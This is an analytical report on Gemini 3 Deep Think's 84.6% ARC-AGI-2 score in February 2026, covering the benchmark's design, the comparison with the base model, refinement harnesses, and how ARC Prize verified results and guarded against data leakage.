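# Gemini 3 Deep Think's 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 in February 2026

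## The puzzles, the scoring and the February 2026 result

On 12 February 2026 Google released an upgraded version of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini language models that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel before answering. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of abstract reasoning and runs AI models on them, reported that the system scored 84.6% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark at a cost of $13.62 per task. On the older and easier ARC-AGI-1 it scored 96.0%, at $7.17 per task.

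ARC-AGI stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence. Both versions consist of puzzles on coloured grids. The solver studies a few worked examples, infers the rule and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require no language or schooling, and the foundation (ARC Prize for short) looks for ones that people can solve and AI systems cannot. Google called the ARC-AGI-2 score "unprecedented" in its announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, and listed it with other scores, such as 48.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Other models have since scored higher. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% as of November 2026.

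### What a task looks like

Each task starts with at least two demonstration pairs, and typically three. A pair consists of an input grid and the output grid that a hidden rule produces from it. The solver then gets a test input and has to construct its output grid. Grids are rectangles from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell holds one of ten values. The data files store these values as the digits 0 to 9, which a language model works from directly. People see the values as colours, and the match between colours and digits is arbitrary, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide*.

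The solver must also work out the answer's height and width from the rule, and every cell must match. A 30 by 30 grid with one wrong cell out of 900 gets no credit. Some developers track the share of correct cells for their own purposes, but it does not count toward the score.

A solver gets two attempts at each test input, and one exact match is enough. When ARC Prize (2025) launched the benchmark, it said it allowed two attempts because some tasks are deliberately ambiguous and take two guesses to settle, and because the designers may have overlooked ambiguities in others.

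Some tasks have more than one test input. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that 68% of the tasks tried out on people had one test input and 29% had two. The dataset's documentation, ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, defines success as getting all of a task's test grids right. ARC Prize tested Deep Think on a set of 120 tasks, each worth about 0.8 percentage points. The 84.6% score cannot be the share of tasks solved in that sense, because 101 solved tasks would make 84.2% and 102 would make 85.0%. It fits 101.5 tasks, which is possible if a task with two test grids counts for half when the solver gets only one right. So solvers seem to get partial credit for solving some of a task's grids, though never for part of a grid.

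### A worked example

Here is an invented puzzle, much easier than anything in ARC-AGI-2. Zero is an empty cell and 5 is grey.

```
Example 1             Example 2
input    output       input    output
0 2 0    0 0 0        0 0 0    0 0 0
0 0 0    0 0 0        0 0 3    0 0 0
0 0 0    0 2 0        0 0 0    0 0 0
5 5 5    5 5 5        0 0 0    0 0 3
                      0 5 5    0 5 5
```

In both examples the coloured cell moves straight down two rows. Two rules reproduce both outputs exactly. The first is to move every coloured cell down two rows and leave the grey alone, and a hasty solver could stop there. The second is that the coloured cell falls until something grey stops it. The two rules give different outputs on the test grid.

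```
Test input    Falls until stopped    Moves down two rows
4 0 6         0 0 0                  0 0 0
0 0 0         4 0 0                  0 0 0
5 0 0         5 0 0                  4 0 6
0 0 0         0 0 6                  0 0 0
0 0 5         0 0 5                  0 0 5
```

The middle grid is the right answer. Under the two-row rule, the 4 lands on a grey cell and overwrites it, while the 6 stops in empty space. Eleven of the fifteen cells still match the right answer, but the attempt scores zero.

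Logic alone does not exclude the wrong rule, because it fits the examples. Everyday knowledge about objects counts against it, since solid things do not pass into one another and the moving cell came to rest touching grey in both examples. A solver who is still unsure can submit one grid for each rule.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

The format comes from François Chollet, then a researcher at Google and later a co-founder of the ARC Prize Foundation. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) objects to the habit of judging AI by its skill at particular tasks, because developers can give a system as much skill as they like by building in knowledge of the task or training it on unlimited data. Playing chess well is evidence of intelligence in a person, who must have learned the game with a general ability to learn, but a chess program can play equally well without that ability.

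Chollet proposed to measure intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, how much experience it had, and how far the new situations differ from that experience. By this definition, if two systems have similar prior knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks that neither knew in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. If they reach equal skill after equal practice, the one that started with less knowledge is more intelligent. Chollet offered this as a useful definition for research and did not claim it was the only correct one.

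An ARC task is a small version of this set-up. *PotARCin* (2026), a later study of the same puzzles, describes the demonstrations as the experience and the rule that the solver infers from them as the skill. In the falling puzzle, the solver must infer the rule from two pairs of grids and then apply it. Each real task has its own rule, so what a solver learned on one should be of little use on the next.

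For this to work, the tasks must be new to both the solver and its developer. Chollet also wanted a test that nobody could practise for, so he asked that it avoid tasks "for which new data can be generated at will". An ARC score, the percentage of puzzles solved, measures skill, and it bears on intelligence in Chollet's sense only to the extent that the solver did not gain that skill through prior practice.

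The other thing to control is prior knowledge. Chollet took the permitted list from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology about the assumptions with which human thinking starts. It has four parts:

- objects and simple physics: things hold together, persist when hidden and affect each other by contact;
- agents that pursue goals;
- small numbers, with counting, comparing, adding and subtracting;
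- basic geometry, such as symmetry, direction, and inside and outside.

The falling puzzle draws on the first of these. The tasks exclude words, arrows, pictures of cats and other things people learn from their culture. Chollet treated Core Knowledge as innate, while Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) later wrote in *ARC Prize 2025* that children acquire it very early, typically before the age of four. Either way, nearly every test-taker should have it.

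That makes for a fair comparison between people, and between people and a machine that starts with similar knowledge. Chollet's paper also implies that AI systems with more extensive prior knowledge should not take such a test at all, which makes a language model trained on a large part of the internet a questionable candidate, whatever it scores.

### What ARC-AGI-2 added

AI systems scored poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for about five years, although some of its puzzles could be solved by brute force. The best entry in the first competition, in 2020, solved 20% of the hidden tasks by program search, trying combinations of ready-made grid operations until one reproduced the examples. Chollet and colleagues later pooled that year's entries and found that together they had solved 49% of the hidden tasks, mostly with variants of the same method. Nearly half the test could therefore be solved with computing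 power instead of the inference it was meant to measure. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 88% using very heavy computation, which left little room to measure further progress on ARC-AGI-1.

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same format. ARC Prize removed from the evaluation sets every task that an entry had solved in 2020. The new tasks generally have larger grids, more objects and more ideas per puzzle. The main change is how the ideas combine, and Chollet and colleagues describe four ways this happens.

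Many ARC-AGI-2 tasks have several rules that apply at once and interact. In one, the solver must crop the input to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects, and fit each into the hole of the same shape. Most ARC-AGI-1 tasks, like the invented puzzle above, could be solved with a single transformation such as "objects fall down".

Other tasks require the solver to apply a rule repeatedly, with each step depending on the last. In one, the solver places objects one after another, and the position and orientation of each depend on those already placed. It is practically impossible to tell where the fifth object goes without first placing the other four.

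A rule may also change with its context. In one task, the solver pulls out shapes and stacks them on the left or right side of the grid, depending on a cue such as the colour of a shape's outline. The falling puzzle would work this way if the cells fell when the grey was solid and rose when it had a gap.

Finally, some tasks contain symbols whose meaning the solver has to work out within the task. In one, small coloured rectangles with holes serve as a key. A rectangle with two holes gives the colour for every shape with two holes. At the launch, ARC Prize reported that AI systems faced with such symbols checked for symmetry, tried reflections and identified which elements were connected, but did not assign the symbols any meaning. The same systems were reliable when a task had one or very few rules that applied everywhere.

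ARC-AGI-2's designers had studied the reasoning models of the time and aimed new tasks at their weaknesses. This made the benchmark a good test of whether later models would overcome those weaknesses, but it is less clear that it would reveal ones nobody had noticed yet.

ARC-AGI-2 tasks also take people longer than ARC-AGI-1 tasks, although at least two people solved each evaluation task. Chollet and colleagues put the average time at 2.7 minutes. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its next benchmark, gives about 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 task and about 30 for one from ARC-AGI-1. The two ARC-AGI-2 figures differ, but both are several times the ARC-AGI-1 figure.

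### The public, semi-private and private sets

The benchmark has 1,360 tasks, according to *ARC-AGI-2*, a description by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Of these, 1,000 are for training and 360 are for evaluation, with the evaluation tasks split into three sets of 120. The public training tasks range from very easy to very hard and teach the format and the Core Knowledge that the benchmark assumes.

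The ARC-AGI-2 training set has 1,000 tasks, according to ARC Prize's documentation of the data files, and combines tasks from ARC-AGI-1 with new ones. In their report on the 2025 competition, Chollet and colleagues incorrectly give the number as 400 and describe the tasks as imported from ARC-AGI-1. The smaller number probably comes from the ARC-AGI-1 training set, which has 400 tasks. The paper that introduced ARC-AGI-2 mentions those 400 tasks but gives no total for the new training set.

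Anyone can download the public evaluation set. Developers can use it to check their systems, but they can also tune or train a system on it, perhaps without meaning to. A high score on the public tasks is therefore weak evidence of how well a system will do on new ones.

The private set is for the foundation's yearly competition. Entrants submit their programs, which run without internet access on machines belonging to Kaggle, a company that hosts data-science contests, so the tasks never reach any other company. A commercial model such as Gemini cannot be entered because it runs on its owner's servers, and the puzzles would have to be sent there.

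Deep Think's 84.6% is its score on the semi-private set, 120 tasks that ARC Prize has not published but sends to the companies whose models it tests. ARC Prize requires those companies to agree not to keep the data, but acknowledges in its testing policy that some leakage over time is still possible.

Scores can also leak information about a hidden set. Four ARC-AGI-1 competitions used the same 100 private tasks, and Chollet and colleagues estimate that entrants received about 10,000 scores on them. Each score gave entrants a little information about which changes to a program helped on those tasks. The ARC-AGI-2 competition uses the semi-private set for the running standings and the private set for the final ranking after entries close.

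A score on one set is informative about the others only if all three are equally hard. Chollet and colleagues sorted the tasks so that average human accuracy differed by at most one percentage point between the sets. ARC Prize's benchmark overview, *ARC-AGI-2*, therefore suggests that the scores of an AI system that has not been fitted to the public tasks should differ by less than one point. That is optimistic for a single run, because scores on two sets of 120 tasks can differ by a few points through luck. Under the testing policy, a gap of up to three points counts as good agreement.

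### Where the scores started

When ARC-AGI-2 launched on 24 March 2025, ARC Prize listed GPT-4.5, then OpenAI's largest conventional language model, at 0.0%. Models that reasoned before answering hardly did better. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.0% at its high setting, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 0.3%. ARC Prize used partial results to estimate scores of 1% for OpenAI's o1-pro and 4% for the low-compute version of the o3 preview. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.3%, according to eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 'Significantly Raises the Bar for AI'*.

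By mid-May, o3-mini and the released version of o3 shared the best ARC-AGI-2 score, 3.0%. The same version of o3 scored 53.0% on ARC-AGI-1. Chollet and colleagues advise against treating ARC-AGI-2 scores below 5% as meaningful, because a few lucky pattern matches can produce them. O3-mini's rise from 0.0% in March to 3.0% in May is an example, since 3.0% of 120 tasks is fewer than four puzzles.

At the launch, the highest figure for an AI system was ARC Prize's projection that the o3 preview might reach 15 to 20% if someone spent thousands of dollars on each task. Less than eleven months later, Deep Think scored 84.6% at $13.62 per task.

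## Which system was tested, and why its score rose from 45.1% to 84.6%

ARC Prize listed the system that scored 84.6% as "Gemini 3 Deep Think (2/26)". The "2/26" stands for February 2026 and distinguishes the system from an earlier one that Google also called Gemini 3 Deep Think. Google presented the earlier system in November 2025 with an ARC-AGI-2 score of 45.1%, and replaced it with the new one on 12 February 2026. Google did not mention which language model the new system ran on when announcing it.

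Google has since renamed the system *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*. Google DeepMind's product page of that name describes the mode as "built on top of Gemini 3.1 Pro". The page's results on ARC-AGI-2, Humanity's Last Exam and a set of programming contests, dated February 2026, match those in the announcement.

Google replaced the language model underneath Deep Think, and the published scores suggest that this accounts for most of the rise in the score. Improvements to the Deep Think mode itself could also have contributed.

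### How Deep Think works

Gemini 3 Pro, like other reasoning models, writes out intermediate steps before it answers, using tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A developer can often get better answers from such a model without retraining it by letting it do more computation on each question. Researchers call this computation test-time compute. The model can use it to extend one line of reasoning, to follow several in parallel, or to do both.

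Google has only outlined how Deep Think does this. Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, credits the mode's scores to "advanced parallel reasoning to explore multiple hypotheses simultaneously". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes Deep Think as an optional setting that takes effect when the model answers, which would make it a way of running Gemini rather than a separate model.

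On an ARC puzzle, a hypothesis would be a candidate rule. When different lines of reasoning lead to different rules, as they might in the falling puzzle, Deep Think has to choose which answers to submit.

Google has not explained how Deep Think chooses an answer, and the method could make a large difference. Suppose that five lines of reasoning find the two-row rule and three find the right one. A majority vote would pick the wrong rule. Checking the rules against the examples would not help either, because both fit. A system that judged which rule was more plausible might still get it right. Google has also not disclosed how many lines Deep Think runs, whether they share partial results, or whether the model had extra training for working this way. Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026), a note on the February scores, gives ARC Prize's website as the source of the ARC-AGI-2 result and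 does not describe how the mode works.

In one example from ARC Prize, Deep Think used more than 1,400 times as many reasoning tokens as Gemini 3 Pro. Chollet and colleagues report that on task 4cd1b7b2 from ARC-AGI-1, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens, about the length of a short paragraph, and Deep Think used 138,000, about the length of a novel.

The example concerns the late-2025 version of Deep Think. Gemini 3 Pro solved the puzzle without the extra reasoning, so the example does not show that this reasoning was useful. Chollet and colleagues use it to show that the higher reasoning modes write much more even when a task does not require it. They argue that on harder tasks, the additional length lets a model explore other rules and check its work. They found signs of this in the reasoning of several models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, for example, detected that its solution broke one of the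 puzzle's constraints and wrote, "I need to re-examine the box configuration".

More reasoning does not help with every task. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), reports Google's tests of the model's hacking skills with and without Deep Think. When the testers accounted for the cost of computation, the model did considerably worse with Deep Think than without it. Even with a lot of computation, Deep Think did not seem to make the model more capable at these tasks.

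### The status of the 45.1% score

*A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025) first reported the earlier score of 45.1%, "with code execution, ARC Prize Verified", when Google introduced Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. Google had then given Deep Think to safety testers but not to the public. On 4 December it opened the mode to subscribers of its most expensive plan, and Doshi repeated the 45.1% "with code execution" but did not call it verified.

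A day later, in its review of the year, the foundation named Claude Opus 4.5 the top verified commercial model, at 37.6% (ARC Prize, 2025). It must not have counted Deep Think's 45.1% as a verified result for a commercial model.

ARC Prize had nevertheless tested Deep Think, because the same review quotes the system's reasoning from "our Gemini 3 verification". A possible explanation is in the notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which also cover the older benchmarks. Results marked "preview" are unofficial and may rest on incomplete testing. According to another note, ARC Prize estimated one model's costs from Gemini 3 Pro's prices and planned to retest the model after its release. That description fits the November version of Deep Think, which the public could not yet use. The 45.1% is therefore best read as a preview score, and Google presented it as more official than ARC Prize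 did by labelling it "ARC Prize Verified".

This affects the claim that Deep Think's score nearly doubled in three months. 84.6 is 1.88 times 45.1, but the earlier score was a preview and the later one was verified. If the November test was incomplete, the 45.1% may be too low. ARC Prize marks a task as wrong when a model fails to produce an output for it, so a system that often ran out of time would lose points on puzzles it might have solved. Some of the rise would then come only from the newer system finishing more of its answers. Neither Google nor ARC Prize has published how many tasks, if any, the November system left unanswered.

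The two tests may also have differed in the tools they allowed. With code execution, a model can write a candidate rule as a small program and run it on the example grids to quickly catch a wrong rule. Google said the November score used code execution but didn't mention it for the February score. Earlier versions of Deep Think had tools built in. When Epoch AI tested the previous generation through the Gemini app for *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, the system could run code and search the web.

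Even if the two tests were fully comparable, a doubled score would not mean doubled ability. The increase corresponds to about 47 more puzzles out of 120. If many of those puzzles were about equally hard, a modest improvement could have been enough to solve most of them. Google did not make this distinction when it described a similar jump, from 31.1% to 77.1%, as more than double "the reasoning performance" of the earlier model.

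### How much of the gain came from the base model

That jump belongs to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released on 19 February 2026, a week after the new Deep Think. ARC Prize verified its score of 77.1% without Deep Think. Its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, had a verified score of 31.1%. These two figures make it possible to compare how much the base model and the Deep Think mode each contributed.

| | Base model alone | With Deep Think | Difference |
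|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 31.1% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 45.1% (preview) | 14.0 points |
| February 2026 | 77.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 84.6% | 7.5 points |
| Rise | 46.0 points | 39.5 points | |

The base model's score rose by 46.0 points and Deep Think's by 39.5, so Deep Think's lead over the base model shrank from 14.0 points to 7.5.

Deep Think had less room to raise the score in February because the base model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed on only 22.9% of the test. Its smaller gain therefore doesn't show that the mode got worse. A fairer measure is the share of the base model's failures that Deep Think turned into successes, which rose from 20% in November (14.0 of 68.9 points) to 33% in February (7.5 of 22.9 points).

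This measure also gives a rough split of the gain. If the February mode had still fixed only 20% of the base model's failures, the new Deep Think would have scored about 81.8%. By this estimate, about 37 of the 39.5 points came from the new base model and about 3 from a better mode.

The second of these numbers is much less certain than the first. The 7.5-point difference in February amounts to nine puzzles, and luck can move a score by a few points. The base model's rise of 46.0 points amounts to 55 puzzles, far too many for luck to explain. The doubts about the November score matter less here than for the claim of doubling. If unfinished answers lowered that score, the older mode was better than it looked, and improvements to the mode explain even less of the gain. Some of the original 14.0 points may also have come from code execution rather than parallel reasoning.

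The pattern is the same on Humanity's Last Exam. Between November and February, the base model's score without tools rose from 37.5% to 44.4%, and Deep Think's rose from 41.0% to 48.4%. The mode added 3.5 points in November and 4.0 in February, so nearly all of Deep Think's improvement matches the base model's. On ARC-AGI-1, the mode seems to have added nothing. The new Deep Think scored 96.0%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98%, according to an ARC Prize post quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost far less to run on both tests.

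All this assumes that the February Deep Think ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, as Google has said. *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, Google's release announcement, mentions the previous week's Deep Think update and calls the new model "the upgraded core intelligence that makes those breakthroughs possible". Google states the link directly on the later product page and treats Deep Think as a mode of Gemini 3.1 Pro in the model card.

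Google has not confirmed that the model inside Deep Think on 12 February was identical to the preview it released a week later, so this remains an inference. The 77.1% also comes from Gemini 3.1 Pro at its "high" reasoning level, while *Gemini Takes the Lead*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Deep Think as separate from the model's three ordinary levels. A single line of reasoning inside Deep Think could therefore score somewhat higher or lower than 77.1%, though it would have to score far lower to change the conclusion.

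The link was not obvious in the first week. Some observers, including thezvi, believed Google had kept the old model and built better software around it. They were debating whether Google should have published new safety tests with the upgrade. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argued that anyone willing to spend more on computation could already go far beyond Deep Think with existing models, so the release itself changed little. That argument weakened when it turned out that Google had also changed the model. Google published safety results for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode with the model card on 19 February.

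Attributing the gain to the base model does not explain why that model improved so much in three months. In the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card, Google says the model is based on Gemini 3 Pro and refers readers to the older model's card for the architecture and training data. The older card describes training by trial and error on reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving data, but it cannot explain a difference between the two models.

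The new model also improved on most of the other tests in the card, but by less. Its score on BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find information on the web, rose by 26.7 points, the largest increase after ARC-AGI-2's 46.0 among the tests scored in percentages. On MMMU-Pro, which tests understanding of images and text together, its score fell by half a point. A large gain on one benchmark can be a sign that the developer trained on similar material. It can also happen because the benchmark had the most room for improvement, and Gemini 3 Pro already scored above 90% on some of the others.

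### What repeated checking can add

Independent developers have built refinement harnesses, programs that make a model repeatedly propose, check and revise an answer. The model itself doesn't change, so any gain comes from how the program uses it. These results offer another way to judge how much extra reasoning can do.

ARC puzzles suit this method because each one comes with its own check. A rule that fails to reproduce the example outputs must be wrong, and a program can find that out without knowing the answer to the test. A typical harness works like this:

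1. It shows the model the example pairs and asks for a rule, often written as computer code.
2. It runs the code on the example inputs and compares the results with the correct outputs.
3. If they differ, it gives the model this feedback and asks for a better rule.
4. Once a rule reproduces every example, it applies that rule to the test input.

Some harnesses work on many candidate solutions at once. Jeremy Berman, a developer who twice held the highest score on an ARC benchmark, had language models write hundreds of small programs for a task, ranked them by how well they did on the examples, and refined the best ones. *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* explains that he replaced the programs with plain English instructions for ARC-AGI-2 because many of the new rules were too intricate to express neatly in code.

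Repeated checking removes rules that contradict the examples, but it cannot distinguish between rules that fit every example, such as the two in the falling puzzle.

The best-known result of this kind came from Poetiq, a small AI company. On 20 November 2025, two days after Gemini 3 Pro was released, Poetiq announced preliminary scores for a harness that used the model. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the company described a loop in which the system proposes a solution, evaluates the feedback, refines its answer, and audits its own work to decide when it is finished. Poetiq published the code, and ARC Prize tested a version built on Gemini 3 Pro. That version scored 54% on the semi-private set, compared with 31% for the model alone.

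The harness therefore added 23 points to the base model's score, compared with the 14 that Deep Think had added to the same model. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) points out that the harness also cost less than half as much per task as Deep Think. Poetiq reported similar accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5 as the base model, at about twice the cost, so the method does not seem to depend on anything specific to Gemini. ARC Prize relayed the Claude result without verifying it.

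Poetiq added 23 points to Gemini 3 Pro's score, a third of the 69 that model had missed. The new Deep Think scored 7.5 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is also about a third of what that model had missed. The comparison is loose, because the puzzles a stronger model fails are probably harder. Still, it suggests that Deep Think's gain is ordinary for this much extra work and can be explained without a new kind of reasoning.

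The same figures count against the early theory that Google had only improved the software around the old model. Going from 31.1% to 84.6% that way would have required fixing 78% of Gemini 3 Pro's failures, more than twice the share that Poetiq's harness fixed.

Chollet and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that AI companies would eventually build general versions of these harnesses into their own products, where customers would not see them. Deep Think may already contain a similar harness, but Google has not described it in enough detail to tell. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on its own, 23 points more than its predecessor did with Poetiq's harness, which suggests that much of the benefit no longer depended on such additions.

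## How ARC Prize verified the score

ARC Prize verified the 84.6% by running the test itself rather than taking the figure from Google. Because Deep Think runs on Google's servers, ARC Prize had to send the puzzles there and rely on Google not to keep them. Verification is therefore strong evidence that Deep Think gave the answers ARC Prize counted, but weaker evidence that Google had never seen the puzzles.

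### From configuration to published score

ARC Prize tests models with an open-source program, which anyone can download and run on the public puzzles. ARC Prize's *Testing systems with ARC-AGI* (2024) documents the program. A copy from 31 January 2026, twelve days before the Deep Think result, describes these steps:

1. ARC Prize writes a configuration for the model, a short text entry with its name, the company that runs it, the maximum length of its output and its price per million tokens.
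2. The program sends each puzzle to the company's servers, and the model returns an answer grid.
3. The program repeats this for each attempt that the rules allow. If a request fails for technical reasons, the program sends it again within the same attempt, so a dropped connection does not use up a guess.
4. A separate scoring program compares the saved answers with the solutions. This happens on ARC Prize's side, so the solutions never have to go to the company.

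ARC Prize then publishes the score. For the public puzzles, it also releases the model's answers, the time and cost of each, and the result on every task, according to its *Official Testing Policy*. It does not release the answers to the semi-private puzzles. In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), Johan Land describes having a puzzle-solving program tested this way. ARC Prize verified the program at 72.9%, the highest score on its leaderboard shortly before Deep Think's. Land could not see the records of that run and had to study the program's mistakes on the public set instead.

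The prompt given with each puzzle should not favor any model. ARC Prize says it tries to give every test-taker, human or AI, the same information and no hints about strategy. Changes in wording can make scores harder to compare. In June 2026 ARC Prize rewrote the standard prompt for its next benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, but did not retest the six models it had already scored because that would have cost an estimated $40,000. Its posts on the change appear in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

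Deep Think's score came out on the day Google released the upgrade, so ARC Prize must have tested it earlier, with access from Google. ARC Prize promises to publish such results within 30 days of a model's release and does not let sponsors delay them, which prevents a company from hiding a bad score for a model it has released. A company could still have a model tested, dislike the score and release a later version instead. ARC Prize discourages this by telling companies that its tests are not a development tool and that they "should not expect continuous optimization cycles".

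### Which rules already applied in February

The policy quoted here dates from November 2026, nine months after the Deep Think test, and older documents confirm only some of its rules. ARC Prize introduced the label "ARC Prize Verified" in November 2025 and explained its requirements at the time. A March 2026 copy of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 Leaderboard* lists several conditions for the published scores.

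| Rule | Earliest dated evidence |
|---|---|
| Only scores on unpublished puzzles count as verified | November 2025 |
| Academics from outside oversee the method, and donations do not affect it | November 2025 |
| ARC Prize publishes the testing program | January 2026 |
| A run may cost at most $10,000, and missing answers count as wrong | March 2026 |
| ARC Prize uses a single run and does not average | November 2026 |
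| The model gets no tools unless the configuration declares them | November 2026 |
| Staff with a personal interest in a company stay out of decisions about it | November 2026 |

The last three rules may well be older than the November policy, but it is an inference that they covered the February test.

ARC Prize may have made its wording on data retention stricter. In February, a reader in an online discussion quoted a passage from the policy in which ARC Prize promised to "work closely with model providers" so that they would keep none of the semi-private data. The November version requires a formal agreement from every company.

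### One run and a spending limit

Using a single run prevents anyone from testing a model several times and publishing the best result. It also means ARC Prize sends the puzzles out less often. But a lucky result becomes the published score just as a typical one would. Because ARC Prize does not repeat the test and average the results, the score cannot show how much Deep Think's performance varies between runs.

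ARC Prize ran the ARC-AGI-2 test and allowed two attempts per question, so Google DeepMind's usual scoring methods don't apply to this result. Google DeepMind says that its Gemini scores count one attempt per question unless it specifies otherwise, and that it averages several trials on smaller benchmarks.

The $10,000 limit keeps testing affordable for a small nonprofit and prevents companies from buying a high score with unlimited computation. It allows about $83 for each of the 120 puzzles. The Deep Think run cost $13.62 per puzzle, or about $1,634 in total.

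A run that breaks this rule is easy to spot from its cost. In June 2026 ARC Prize noticed that its ARC-AGI-3 test of Claude Opus 4.8 had cost more than $10,000. It reported the score anyway and announced a hard limit per game for later tests. Because the limit applies to retail prices, it does not directly cap how much computation a company uses for each answer.

### Whether Deep Think used tools

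ARC Prize says it turns on neither code execution nor web search by default, and that it declares any exception in the model's published configuration. Running code could have helped Deep Think catch wrong rules before it answered, while a search query could leak parts of a hidden puzzle.

The configuration records only what ARC Prize requested. If Deep Think runs code on Google's servers as part of its normal operation, ARC Prize could receive a finished grid with no sign that code had been run.

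The available evidence does not settle whether the February run used tools such as code execution. Google's evaluation notes mention search and code for Humanity's Last Exam but not for ARC-AGI-2. Google may have dropped the phrase "with code execution" from its November description because the new run had no such tool, or it may have just left the detail out. ARC Prize's default rule makes a run without tools more likely, but that rule appears only in the later policy and cannot exclude tools inside Google's system.

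ARC Prize also tests models on ARC-AGI-2 by having them predict answers directly. The model receives a puzzle and returns a grid, and ARC Prize adds no software to check or revise the answer. This prevents differences in such software from affecting the comparison between models.

The rule does not restrict what a company does on its own servers. Land's program, whose code is public, produced up to 29 candidate answers per puzzle using text, images and code, then had a language model compare the reasoning behind them in three parallel judgements. Deep Think could do something similar on Google's servers and still count as a direct predictor. The 84.6% is therefore a score for everything Google runs under the name Deep Think, which may be more than a single language model.

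### The promise not to keep the puzzles

Under a zero-data-retention agreement, a company does not store the prompts it receives or its model's answers. This is meant to keep the semi-private puzzles from being added to later training data, either deliberately or through routine record-keeping.

Google's servers had received the same 120 puzzles several times before the February test. ARC Prize had used the puzzles to test Gemini 3 Pro and to verify programs by Poetiq and Land, both of which used that model. Google would have had to keep its promise each time.

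A company that broke its promise and kept the puzzles could have solved them by hand, even without the solutions. At the average human pace of 2.7 minutes per task, one person could finish all 120 in about five and a half hours. This is not evidence that Google kept the puzzles, but ARC Prize has no direct way to check.

ARC Prize looks for leaks by comparing models' scores on the public and semi-private sets. If models score higher on the public set but the gap narrows over time, the semi-private puzzles may have leaked.

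This check is not very informative for ARC-AGI-2 because the two sets are almost equally hard. A model that has trained on both should score about the same on both, and so should a model that has seen neither. If a model had memorised ten semi-private puzzles that it would otherwise have failed, its semi-private score would rise by 8.3 points. But if it had also memorised ten public puzzles that it would otherwise have failed, the gap between its two scores would not change. The check is better at catching a model that trained only on the public puzzles.

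ARC Prize also applies its three-point limit on the gap between public and semi-private scores when deciding whether to accept scores for outside developers' programs. Land's program scored 76.1% on the public set in Land's own test and 72.9% in ARC Prize's semi-private test. ARC Prize verified the score despite the 3.2-point gap, so either the limit was looser at the time or ARC Prize applied it with some discretion.

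The other main defence is to release a new benchmark roughly once a year, to shift attention to less exposed puzzles. That helps with later results but not with the 84.6%, because ARC-AGI-2 was almost eleven months old when Deep Think scored it.

ARC Prize also relies on companies' commercial interests. Its policy requires commercial model providers to earn more than $10 million a month, on the theory that paying customers push a company to build models that work well in general. A company with many customers does have more to lose from a model that is good only at puzzles, but it could still train the model on leaked puzzles while improving it for customers.

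### The refusal to test Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic required users to let it keep data from the model's use, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. ARC Prize said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

ARC Prize was therefore willing to leave a prominent model off its leaderboard to protect the puzzles. This makes it more credible that ARC Prize also insisted on Google's promise in February, but it doesn't show whether Google kept that promise.

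By November 2026 the refusal had ended, and ARC Prize listed Fable 5 at 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2 without giving the terms of the test. Given ARC Prize's policy, Anthropic must have agreed not to retain the data.

A technical alternative to such promises is to test the model inside a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment whose contents neither side can read freely. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes such a test of a Gemini model. The enclave hid the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, from the evaluators, AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, and hid their prompts and the model's responses from Google DeepMind. A test of this kind on ARC puzzles would greatly reduce the need to trust the company, though it would not reveal whether the company had obtained the puzzles earlier.

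### The argument over the word "verified"

Readers argued in February over whether the score deserved to be called verified. One called it "a pretty big deal" because ARC Prize had certified it on secret problems. Another pointed out that Google's notes use the term "semi-private", while ARC Prize had promised in November 2025 to verify only scores from its "hidden test set". This reader argued that puzzles that pass through Google's servers are barely hidden, because Google could copy them without anyone noticing.

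ARC Prize's terminology explains part of the disagreement. Its policy classes both the semi-private and fully private sets as private because the public can see neither. By that definition, "hidden test set" is a correct label for the semi-private set, but readers could easily take it to mean the fully private set, on which Deep Think has no score. Chollet and colleagues call the fully private set "theoretically free from leakage".

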